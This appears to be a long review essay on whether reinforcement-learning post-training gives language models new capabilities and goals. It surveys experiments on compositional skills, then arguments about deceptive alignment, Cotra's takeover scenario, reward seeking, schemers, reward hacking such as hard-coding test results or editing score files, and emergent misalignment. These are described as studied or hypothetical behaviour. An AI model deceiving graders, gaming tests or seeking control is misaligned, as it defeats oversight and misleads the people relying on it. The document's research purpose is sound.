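In their example, a model that gets each of five independent steps right 30 percent of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24 percent of the time. At 70 percent per step, it solves the problem about 16.8 percent of the time, even though it has learned nothing specific to long problems.

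The test problems were generated in four invented algebraic systems. In one, a simplified version of the Enigma cipher machine, each state is three letters, and two states are combined by adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting from A = 0 and starting again after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were trained by reinforcement learning on single operations only and tested on chains of two to five operations.

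The trained models did much better on the chains. Of the problems that an untrained model had failed 128 times in a row, they solved 22.6 percent at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 percent on those. Success on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities by amplifying old ones. They define a missing capability as one that never appears despite exhaustive sampling, but 128 attempts are far from exhaustive. In their own five-step example, a model with a success rate of 0.0024 would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27 percent of the time, and in 1,000 attempts about 91 percent. Many of the problems they count as newly solvable may have been solvable before with a bit more sampling. This seems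 better described as a large gain in reliability.

Wang and colleagues' results also appear to contradict Yuan and colleagues', since training on single steps was enough in the first experiment but nearly useless in the second. The most likely reason is that the steps combine differently. Wang and colleagues' chains repeat one operation, much like a long sum, and any language model has been trained on many long sums. Yuan and colleagues' problems require a model to nest different functions, which their model had mostly stopped doing.

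Other experiments suggest that Wang and colleagues' result is less typical. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69 percent on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on separate skills may not be enough for problems that combine them, whereas training on combined problems also improved the separate skills. The sharpening explanation is probably right when a model already knows how to chain the steps, but not otherwise.

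Even the sharpening was uneven across models. The Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously done well, while Qwen's performance declined little.

### Controlling pretraining as well

The models in all of these experiments had already been trained on a large part of the internet, so what they knew beforehand is uncertain. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by pretraining their own models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. A program creates a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story about, for example, animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. An attempt counts as correct only if the answer and every intermediate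 step are right, so lucky guesses can't inflate the results.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The base model could still solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. The experimenters then ran reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges:

| Test problems | Base model within 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
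| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 10 operations | Solves nearly all | Better on one attempt, no gain on 128 |
| 11 to 14 operations | Solves some | Gains on 128 attempts after training on 11 to 14 |
| 15 to 20 operations | Solves almost none | Gains on 128 attempts after training on 11 to 14 |

The last row is the most important. Training on somewhat easier problems enabled the models to solve ones that had been practically out of reach, raising pass@128 by as much as 42 percentage points. Training has to start with problems the model sometimes solves, which Zhang and colleagues call the edge of competence. They suggest reassessing the problems as the model improves so that this edge keeps moving outward.

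They also think this resolves the disagreement about natural benchmarks, since a base model that already solves nearly every problem given enough attempts leaves no room for improvement. This explains Yue and colleagues' results on MATH500 well, but it explains their results on Omni-MATH less well, because the base model left almost a third of those problems unsolved and longer training still reduced coverage.

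Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments measured how much prior exposure reinforcement learning needs. The base models learned problems of all lengths in one kind of story. In a second kind, they saw only problems with two operations, and the experimenters varied the share of pretraining data these made up. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds of story equally, with up to 20 operations. The models failed to transfer their skills to the second kind when it had made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. At 1 percent they succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

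If the shares count tokens, one percent is about 100 million tokens, or one for every parameter in the model. The threshold for this tiny model lies between 0.1 and 1 percent, which is not a reliable guide to the threshold for a frontier model. A much larger model trained on far more varied text might need a smaller share, or related material might be enough. Long practice in one setting didn't help the tiny model in another until it had a basic grasp of the second, and this probably holds for larger models too. The tiny model could then combine that grasp with its practice to solve 20-step problems in a setting where pretraining had shown it only two-step ones.

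Zhang and colleagues also used part of a fixed compute budget for mid-training, with ordinary text prediction on problems near the limit of the model's competence. Combining this with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems. Much of the gain from preparing a model for reinforcement learning may therefore come from text prediction, and that gain doesn't challenge the elicitation account.

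### Where the first success comes from

Several later experiments disagree about whether reward can teach a model to combine skills without examples of how to do so. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains when the model was given supervised examples of two-part chains, but none without those examples, even though the model had the separate skills. *Select and Improve* describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues.

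The two studies may differ mainly in how often the model succeeded at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-part chains, and their starting model could solve most of these given enough attempts. *Select and Improve* started with chains of three to five parts, where a model with no experience of chaining may hardly ever have earned a reward.

In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3 percent accuracy on strings passed through four functions, even with a budget of 80 million tokens. A supervised warm-up on combinations of functions reached about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50 percent, with half the token budget.

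*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) sorts such results by whether a model, before training, can carry out each skill separately and whether it produces complete solutions often enough for a training run to find one. If both conditions hold, reinforcement learning amplifies what the model can already do. If the model has the skills but never produces a complete solution, it may first need easier tasks or a few worked examples that combine the skills. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could perform every step reliably but learned nothing from reward because they never sampled a complete solution. Modest supervision on combinations fixed this.

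A result in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) is harder to fit into this scheme. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had to write programs from known building blocks. Supervised training taught the models to combine blocks only if the examples had no shorter solution. A handful of these examples was enough, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts didn't teach them to do this. Reinforcement learning then preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper programs. Since the models could already combine blocks before reinforcement learning began, a lack of early successes doesn't obviously explain the failure.

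Supervised fine-tuning on combined problems isn't reliably better than fine-tuning on separate skills and then using reinforcement learning. In the hardest generalization test in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B reached 10.5 percent accuracy with the first method and 36.9 percent with the second.

Reward seems able to deepen a model's ability to combine skills once the model has a little of that ability, though it doesn't always do so. Developers of large models mostly meet this condition, since they pick tasks that the current model sometimes solves. A run that keeps moving to harder tasks could deepen the ability repeatedly, but none of these small experiments tests how far that can go.

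### Ciphers and chess

A model needs basic skills before it can combine them. When Yuan and colleagues tested their string-trained model on Countdown problems without first teaching it Countdown's basic skills, it failed completely. They leave open whether reinforcement learning could teach both the basic skills and how to combine them without any supervised help.

Marks and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 with different results on whether later training can teach a model a skill it lacks. A team led by Guo found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, while a team led by Donoway found that small models appeared to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch. Both teams seem to have used fine-tuning rather than outcome-based reinforcement learning, so neither result is direct evidence about what outcome-based reinforcement learning can do.

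Fine-tuning can make a skill look easier to acquire than it would be from reward. Training on chess puzzles with their solutions gives the model winning moves, even ones it would never have found, whereas a model learning from reward has to find a move before it can be rewarded for it. So the chess result, if it holds up, is evidence against the view that all training after pretraining merely elicits existing capabilities, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have worked.

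The cipher result isn't a reliable guide to reinforcement learning either, because reward succeeded on Yuan and colleagues' pairs where imitation mostly failed. A shortage of information is probably not the main obstacle, since a cipher that replaces each letter with another has a key of only about 88 bits, which a modest number of graded attempts could in principle convey. But a model also has to become fluent enough in the cipher to get something right, and Zhang and colleagues' failures at 0 and 0.1 percent exposure suggest that it might not if the cipher is truly unfamiliar.

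### Does recombining known skills count as new?

Yuan and colleagues count a strategy as new if it lets a model solve previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining abilities it already has. A proponent of the elicitation account could reply that the model had the abilities all along, but taken to the limit, this reply makes the account impossible to refute. Every computer program combines a few dozen basic instructions, and every formal proof combines a few rules of inference, so a model that knew these would count as already having all of software and mathematics. But if every new combination counts as a new capability, a model gains one whenever it adds a longer column of numbers. Whether a combination counts as new therefore has to depend on what exactly the elicitation account claims.

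These experiments are entirely consistent with the claim that later training adds only a little information. The short instruction "work from the inside out and pass each result on" covers all 390,625 ways of nesting four functions. If Wang and colleagues' batches of 128 count problems, with eight attempts at each, their 100 training steps included 102,400 attempts. At no more than one bit per attempt, the training supplied less than 13 kilobytes of information. Learning to recombine functions can therefore require little information and still greatly expand what a model can do.

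There is less support for the claim that the base model could already do everything if sampled often enough. The claim holds for Yuan and colleagues' single functions and pairs, and for Zhang and colleagues' problems with up to 10 operations. It fails for five nested functions at 1,024 attempts and for many problems with 15 to 20 operations at 128 attempts. So if attempts are limited to a practical number, recombination has produced new capabilities. These are less impressive when the limit is low, as it is at 128 attempts.

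Results are mixed for the strictest claim, that fine-tuning is equivalent to conditioning the base model on evidence. With a pass/fail reward and a very weak KL penalty, the theoretical optimum is the starting model's own output with the failures removed. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on that kind of output, so if conditioning described real training well, supervised training and reinforcement learning on the same pairs should have produced similar results. Supervised training reached 15 percent, while reinforcement learning reached 64 percent. More rounds or better settings might narrow the gap, but conditioning can't currently explain it.

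Oddly, reinforcement learning produced the result that someone who holds the conditioning view should have predicted. Correct answers to nested pairs are evidence of an author who understands nesting, and such an author would also get many triples right. The model trained by reward behaved roughly like that author, unlike the model trained to copy correct solutions.

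## Arguments that heavy optimization creates new goals

The experiments with invented tasks measured what models could do, so they provide almost no evidence about models' goals. Several researchers argue on theoretical grounds that heavy outcome-based training will eventually give models goals that no persona in the pretraining data had. Parts of this argument are solid, but its conclusion depends on guesses.

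"Goal" is a loose term here. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, preferring some future states to others, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. They add that agency has no well-established definition and that the concept may not suit these systems.

### The argument in steps

When a model is trained on long programming tasks and rewarded if the tests pass, training strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts, regardless of why it did it. A model that stops at the first error message will rarely finish a long task, so training favors attempts in which the model planned, noticed problems and kept going. After enough varied tasks, the model may become good at achieving goals in general.

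Many motives could produce the behavior that training rewards. A programmer might fix a bug to help a customer, to win a bonus or out of habit, and the tests would pass in each case. The pretrained prior makes some motives much more likely than others at the start, but a long training run with a weak KL penalty can move a model far from that prior. The model might then end up driven by a motive that no persona would have.

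| Step | How well supported |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome-based reward strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded | Established, since it follows from the update rule |
| Long tasks favor planning and persistence | Well supported as a claim about behavior |
| A model that plans well on many tasks has aims that reach beyond them | Conjecture |
| Many motives would produce the same rewarded behavior | Established in principle, though nobody knows which of them a real model could easily acquire |
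| More training gives a model more room to depart from its pretrained prior | Established in theory when the KL penalty is weak or absent |
| The model uses this room to acquire a motive that no persona has | Conjecture |

A chess program plans well but has no goals outside the game, so skill at achieving goals doesn't imply having wide-ranging ones. We also can't infer how a model will depart from the prior just because it has room to do so.

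### Learned optimizers and the training game

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) presents an early form of the argument. Training searches for parameters that score well, and the resulting model may itself search, choosing actions by how well they serve an objective. That learned objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training tasks. If every training maze has a green door at the exit, an agent that looks for exits and an agent that looks for green doors earn the same reward, and they behave differently only in a maze with a green door somewhere else.

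The same paper described deceptive alignment, in which a model has a different objective from the one it is being trained on, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training won't change its objective. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute this argument for models trained to imitate humans. Their reasoning applies better to pretraining than to outcome-based reinforcement learning, which can reward methods that no human demonstrated.

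Ajeya Cotra developed the argument into a detailed scenario in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). A company called Magma trains a model called Alex, first on prediction and then by reinforcement learning on varied, difficult tasks, with people scoring much of the work. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that the training method keeps working at scale, and that Magma takes only the obvious precautions. Alex becomes a creative planner because Magma selects for planning. It also comes to understand its own training, including the blind spots of the people who score it.

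Alex could do what its trainers intend, or it could do whatever looks best to them, which Cotra calls playing the training game. The behavior would be the same on most tasks, but when Alex can recognize that a grader holds a false belief, agreeing earns more reward than correcting the grader. Hiring more careful graders changes what Alex has to do to mislead them but may not remove the incentive. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the game, and only if training contained no such opportunities. Outcome-based training relies less on people's opinions, but a faulty test creates the same incentive as a mistaken grader.

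Once many copies of Alex are acting in the world with little supervision, taking control would let them secure high reward permanently. It would also protect almost any other aim, so the scenario doesn't require Alex to want reward. If Magma caught a failed attempt and punished it, Alex might just learn to wait for a better chance.

The weakest part of the scenario is the inference from the incentives in training to the model's motives. Some people have suggested to Cotra that honest strategies are simpler or more natural, so training might settle on one even if it received slightly less reward. Cotra replies that it would be dangerous to bet that deep learning will be powerful enough to transform the world yet suboptimal in exactly the way that favors honesty. This is a fair warning to developers, but it doesn't show that training will find the strategy with the highest reward. Reward can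 strengthen only behavior that a model already produces occasionally. Cotra also treats Alex's early training on prediction mainly as a source of understanding, and says much less about the characters Alex might learn from it.

### Imitation and consequences

Those characters are central to Steven Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) about where an AI system's competence comes from. When a system produces the right next step in a plan too difficult to get right by luck, it has either learned what a skilled person would do at that point or chosen the step for its consequences. Byrnes thinks imitation explains nearly all the competence of today's language models, as well as why they seem fairly nice. In pretraining, seeing a person write a word makes the model more likely to write that word itself, so it picks up people's habits and ordinary decency along with their skills.

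An agent that learns only from reward lacks this link. Byrnes imagines watching a man named Ahmed stand in line for ice cream. Such an agent learns that standing in line leads to ice cream, but will join the line only if it already wants some. Watching Ahmed does not make it want to behave like him or care about him.

Byrnes illustrates how much imitation contributes with made-up probabilities that a model will produce a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after preference tuning and 30 percent after outcome-based reinforcement learning. Measured in bits, pretraining contributes log₂(0.001/10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 and the later stages contribute about 8. The later stages therefore account for about 5 percent of the total, more than the 1 percent Byrnes attributes to them.

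Even if the numbers were right, they would be weak evidence about goals, because a few bits can be enough to change whose aims a model pursues.

In his argument about goals, Byrnes sketches a model's behavior as a mix of lasting niceness, niceness that would give way to betrayal if the opportunity arose, and incoherent or grumpy behavior. Preference tuning removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behavior, but it can't separate lasting niceness from the conditional kind because they look the same to a grader. Outcome-based training then selects for success by any means, which Byrnes expects to increase the share of conditional niceness. He has not measured these shares, and relies on the theory and on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

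In the discussion below *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and asks whether they could build up science and technology as people did. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that only a method based on consequences could work for that long, and that the influence of pretraining would fade with each century.

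A commenter objected that human inventors also judge ideas by their results, yet social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless. The commenter suggested that a model trained on human text might inherit similar instincts and keep them as it learned. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating a person before or after a month of study, but much worse at imitating how the person changes during that month. He may be right about how models learn, but it is still unclear whether an inherited character would survive a better learning method.

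The sealed world is also far more extreme than any current training run. Byrnes cites work by Yue and colleagues and by Karan and Du, among others, to support the claim that current models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. Those experiments were small-scale, so they are weak evidence about the largest runs.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In 2022, alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against the inference that, because reinforcement learning maximizes reward, a capable enough agent trained this way will want reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the dispute, summarizes his position: the conclusion needs premises so narrow that they won't apply to future systems.

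Turner gives the example of an agent whose trainer presses a reward button when the agent puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognizing trash and moving toward the can. The agent wasn't thinking about the button, so the press doesn't strengthen any thoughts about it. The agent may later work out what the button does, but pressing it would train the agent to care about pressing buttons, and less trash would end up in the can. An agent that cares about trash therefore has a reason not to press the button.

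Turner also argued against the claim that training selects for reward seekers. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to maximize genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, the agents that earn the most reward are also the best at reaching red objects.

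According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern answered Turner by arguing that reward is the target of many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, looks ahead for moves that lead to a win, so it pursues its training objective fairly directly. Turner was writing about methods that only make rewarded actions more probable, and GRPO is one of these. So gwern's objection does little to weaken Turner's argument as applied to current language models, but it would matter more if developers had models search explicitly for high-scoring actions.

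Pretraining creates a bigger problem for Turner's argument. The trash agent has no thoughts about reward early in training, but a language model has read about graders, scores and cheating before its first rollout. If it reasons that the tests cover only three inputs, writes code for only those three and passes, training strengthens the reasoning along with the code. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this. He now considers reward seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. By his demanding definition, a reward seeker would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one.

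Turner's argument also readily allows for new goals. In his example, reward leads the agent to care about putting trash away. If heavy training works like this, it could well give a model aims that its base model lacked, and these would probably concern the content of its tasks more than the score. Since control would help with many aims besides reward, Cotra's scenario could still happen even if Turner is right about reward.

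### Motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris' behavioral selection model, from December 2025, is a way of comparing such possibilities. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains the basic idea. Different "cognitive patterns" might drive a model's actions, and the actions each pattern leads to in training affect whether training keeps that pattern. Patterns whose actions make training more likely to keep them are more likely to control the model in deployment.

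Several very different patterns do well by this measure. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence over the deployed model, for its own sake. Schemers have some other long-term goal and earn reward because reaching deployment will give them the power to pursue it. Kludges are collections of narrower drives that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering users or writing the expected test results directly into the code.

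Imagine a coding agent that might have ended up with any of three motives. It might want the user's bug fixed, as its developer intended. It might want a high score and fix bugs because that is how to get one. Or it might have a bundle of habits, such as opening the failing test, editing the function it names, and rerunning the test until it passes. If every training task comes with good tests, the agent writes the same code in each case and earns the same reward. New situations could then bring out the difference:

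| Situation after training | Wants the bug fixed | Wants a high score | Has a bundle of habits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The code has a bug but no tests | Finds the bug and checks the fix by hand | Works out how somebody will judge the fix and aims for that | Looks for a failing test, finds none and may get stuck |
| The agent can edit the file that records its score | Leaves the file alone | Edits it if this seems likely to work | Ignores it, since the file never mattered in training |

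As long as the motives earn equal reward, their relative likelihood depends on where the model started and how it learned. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum makes this precise if we assume that the model adopts a motive before it sees the task. Each motive's weight is then its prior probability times exp(average reward/β). If the intended motive starts out a million times as likely as reward seeking and both earn the same reward, it stays a million times as likely.

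If 2 percent of the tasks have faulty tests that reject a correct fix, an agent that wants the bug fixed fails those tasks, while a reward seeker writes whatever passes. Their average rewards are then 0.98 and 1. With β = 0.1, this difference raises the odds of reward seeking by a factor of only e^0.2, or about 1.2. With β = 0.001, the coefficient DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so reward seeking goes from a million times less likely than the intended motive to 485 times as likely. The example shows how a weak penalty can let a few faulty tests overcome a very strong prior, though it isn't a prediction about R1-Zero.

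Training might not go this way, for two reasons. First, a motive that appears once in a million rollouts would appear about five times in R1-Zero's 5.3 million, and the chance that at least one of those fell on a faulty test is about 10 percent. Training might therefore never begin to favor the policy that is best in theory. Second, an agent could earn full reward by adding one more habit, "if a test contradicts the instructions, satisfy the test", which probably takes a much smaller change than acquiring a new overall aim. So a real model that games its tests doesn't thereby show that it wants reward.

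The distinction matters for safety. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a competent reward seeker would find creative new ways to get reward as it became more capable, whereas a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. The post also says the model omits reflection, which might be the main influence on what AI systems come to want. Much of human motivation comes from culture, and the post predicts that AI motives will change in deployment too, especially if systems gain better memory and more ways to communicate with one another.

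### The case for reusing personas

Reinforcement learning can create agency without personas. AlphaZero started from randomly initialized networks and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without training on human games. As Marks and colleagues point out, it had no pretrained prior, so its agency can't have come from a persona. But AlphaZero is weak evidence about how likely this is in a language model, because it had nothing from pretraining to reuse. It also had exact rules, an unambiguous reward and a vast number of games to learn from.

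A language model can already simulate many people pursuing many goals. Marks and colleagues call this ability a kind of "meta-agency", since later training can adapt it to new beliefs and aims. Building a separate planner would duplicate existing machinery.

Developers also train assistants on behavior that suits a persona. Nearly all post-training consists of dialogues in which the Assistant acts as a helpful, knowledgeable and ethical person might. Developers don't train assistants to write strange strings that drive the joints of a robot arm. Long agentic tasks fit this description less well, but a diligent programmer who reads logs and reruns tests is still a familiar kind of character.

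Finally, Marks and colleagues expect deep learning to favor reusing existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses across vertebrates. This is only an analogy, and they call the bias likely rather than proven. The way reinforcement learning explores also gives some support, because if a persona produces nearly every rollout at the start, early successes will mostly strengthen that persona's ways of working. A separate source of agency would then have to compete with a persona that already earns reward.

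Reusing a persona doesn't guarantee good goals. Rewarding a model for cheating may select a character who cheats, and a persona could be ambitious or resentful. A strange goal isn't necessarily new, either. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reply with an unfinished thought about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training rewarded that goal.

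### From operating system to shoggoth

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about how much agency a network has outside the personas it simulates. The operating system view, at one end, holds that the network simulates the Assistant but has no aims of its own. A looser version allows simple additions to the simulation, such as a filter that blocks sexual content. The shoggoth view, at the other end and named after a fictional alien creature, holds that the network has its own, possibly inscrutable goals and plays the Assistant as a role it could drop.

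The router view lies in between. The model always behaves like some persona, but a mechanism shaped by training selects which one, and the selections can serve a goal that none of the personas has. For example, an assistant might switch personas until one holds the user's attention.

Marks and colleagues also describe a router that deceives. A base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the results, so no character lies, but the system as a whole still hides information it has.

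A router of this kind might be simple pattern matching, even if the personas it chose among were extremely capable. Its apparent goal would probably be easy to guess from the training, and it might stop working in unfamiliar situations. It also couldn't act without a persona. These limits make a router less alarming than a shoggoth, but it could still defeat a safety check based only on the Assistant's intentions.

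Hidden agency could still come from characters. Another persona might be playing the Assistant for its own ends. Or the model might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant becomes corrupt, even though the Assistant has no plan to become corrupt. The main character of *Breaking Bad* changes in this way.

Current evidence doesn't decide among these views. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a notebook file and continued the file's code. They take such cases as evidence against a strong shoggoth view, since the model shows no more sign of coherent goals outside dialogues than a base model does. But a goal learned in long agentic sessions might appear only in such sessions. The coin-flip experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also inconclusive, because the network might have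 preferences of its own, it might be predicting stories in which events favor the Assistant, or the Assistant's traits might be carrying over into other voices.

### How more training could change the picture

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect personas to explain most of a model's behavior: post-training adds little that is new, and reusing personas is an easy way to fit the post-training objective. They concede that scaling up post-training may weaken the first reason. Post-training can probably teach some behaviors from scratch, so a massive increase in it would provide more opportunities for non-persona agency and make models less like their base models.

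They are less sure whether reuse would remain the easy solution as training scales. It might not if developers trained models for settings unlike anything in human experience, such as working directly with genomic data or running hundreds of distant factories. But later models learn from text that includes traces of earlier assistants, so future base models may contain a richer concept of an AI assistant, which would give training more to reuse.

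Developers scaled up post-training substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues write that they did not find the persona selection model a weaker predictor of behavior over that year. This is some evidence, since they work closely with the models, but it is an impression rather than a measurement, and it comes from people who find the theory useful. They think it is plausible that the theory will stay as useful as it has been, and also plausible that it will become much less useful.

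*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, describes how a persona might change under heavier training. In the scenario, pretraining gives the model flexible circuitry for simulating authors, and alignment training sets that circuitry to simulate a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. Training on long tasks then distorts this persona. The model's concept of honesty narrows until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie, and finishing the task begins to take priority over being truthful.

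The scenario also describes how a means could become an end. At first the model gathers information and resources because they help it assist people. Working through that justification every time takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the justification but leaves the pursuit of information and resources. Later models develop drives such as writing code that works, budgeting compute well, and gaining knowledge and power. Developers do penalize wasted effort, as Cursor did with Composer 2, so this kind of pressure exists, but the idea that it can turn a means into a lasting goal is still conjecture.

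Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked whether and how the scenario differed from the persona selection theory. He tentatively answered that in *AI 2027*, more reinforcement learning distorts the existing persona instead of switching to a new one. One of the theory's co-authors replied that it was hard to tell whether the goals in the scenario belonged to the Assistant or to the underlying network. Kokotajlo said they belonged to the Assistant, but that the distinction was breaking down because so much training had made the model quite different from a text predictor.

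They eventually agreed on a description of what Kokotajlo had in mind. The trained model would still contain something descended from the Assistant, but it would look less and less like any persona in the pretraining data. Similarly, a bat's wing has the same basic bones as the limb it evolved from, though that limb could not fly. In that case, Marks and colleagues could be right that training reuses the machinery of personas, and the elicitation account could still be wrong about goals.

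## Reward hacking and agent misconduct as evidence about goals

When a model earns reward by exploiting a faulty grader, training strengthens whatever led to the exploit. The model might have learned a trick for a few kinds of task, become more like a character who cheats, or picked up a general aim of scoring well. The cheating looks the same in each case, so evidence about goals has to come from the model's behavior in other situations. The best evidence so far comes from an OpenAI training run, in which reinforcement learning seems to have made a model more sensitive to what it thought a grader rewarded, though it is still unclear whether that sensitivity belongs to a persona.

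### What a cheating model may have learned

Suppose a coding model has learned to pass badly designed tests by writing the expected results into its code. Its behavior in new situations would depend on what it took from this:

| New situation | Learned trick | Character who cheats | Aim of scoring well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A task with an unfamiliar flaw in its grader | Probably misses the flaw | May exploit it | Looks for such flaws and exploits them |
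| A personal question with no grader in sight | Answers normally | May be dishonest or hostile | Answers normally, or tries to please an imagined grader |
| The model comes to believe that graders reward honesty | Keeps using the trick | Cheats when it expects to get away with it | Becomes honest wherever it expects grading |

A character could also care about scores. Pretraining text describes many students who only want to know what will be on the exam, and a model that played one of them would seek reward without any non-persona agency. So reward seeking would not by itself refute the persona selection model. A model that pursued reward through whichever character was useful would be stronger evidence against it.

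What a model has learned may also change during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how repeated optimization against imperfect graders could turn a narrow shortcut into a general strategy for pursuing whatever the grader rewards. This is a conceptual framework, and a given model might never learn more than the shortcut.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can change a model's behavior far outside the tasks it covers. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. As Marks and colleagues recount, the model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. This effect, called emergent misalignment, also appeared in GPT-4o after training on bad advice in narrow domains.

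If the model had learned only a coding trick, the change would have been confined to its code. A goal of scoring well doesn't explain the result either, because threatening humanity is unlikely to earn a high score. Marks and colleagues explain it by the kind of person who would write such code. Someone who hides security holes in a program written for an unsuspecting user is more likely than most programmers to be malicious. Training on the code therefore makes a malicious Assistant more probable, and a malicious Assistant will say malicious things about other subjects too.

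Research on model internals fits this explanation. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions in activation space for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Prompting for a trait and fine-tuning it into the model both shifted activations along that trait's direction.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the misbehavior appears on some questions more than others. They found that a pretrained model's activations as it read a question could predict how aligned the answer would be after narrow fine-tuning, so part of the pattern apparently existed before the fine-tuning. They also tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned.

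These experiments used models that copied bad behavior from examples. A model that finds an exploit during outcome-based training may already have learned a lot about graders, so the same narrow misbehavior might generalize differently.

### Changing what the behavior means

If training on insecure code works by changing the model's view of the Assistant, its effect should depend on whether the prompt asked for insecure code. In inoculation prompting, developers keep the bad behavior in the training examples but rewrite the prompts to request it. When they do this with insecure code, the model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act and doesn't encourage bullying the way praise for real bullying would.

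However, an inoculated model still learns the bad behavior. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a model trained on insecure code with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that called the model malicious and evil. The model behaved well with no system prompt, or with one that told it to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehavior back, and "You write insecure code" and even a prompt about writing secure code did so to some degree.

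The persona selection model is compatible with misbehavior that depends on context, since it allows context to change which persona appears. A habit triggered by context would produce much the same behavior. In either case, a model can pass an ordinary test and still misbehave in the right context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that several common interventions can hide emergent misalignment in this way.

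Inoculation also works on traits that have little to do with good or bad character. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), used 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for testing. In one experiment, training favored answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts, but its answers got hardly any shorter. How strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted the effect of training with that prompt.

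If the prompt already makes the model brief, training on brief answers has little left to change. The same explanation would apply to insecure code, without any inference about the kind of person who writes it. The success of inoculation prompting is therefore weaker evidence for personas than it first appears.

### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for emergent misalignment in a more realistic setting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites their study among the evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those used in training. The 2026 paper also cites the study for inoculation prompting, which here means telling the model during training that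 hacking is acceptable. According to the 2026 paper, this reduces the problem but can still leave undesirable behavior.

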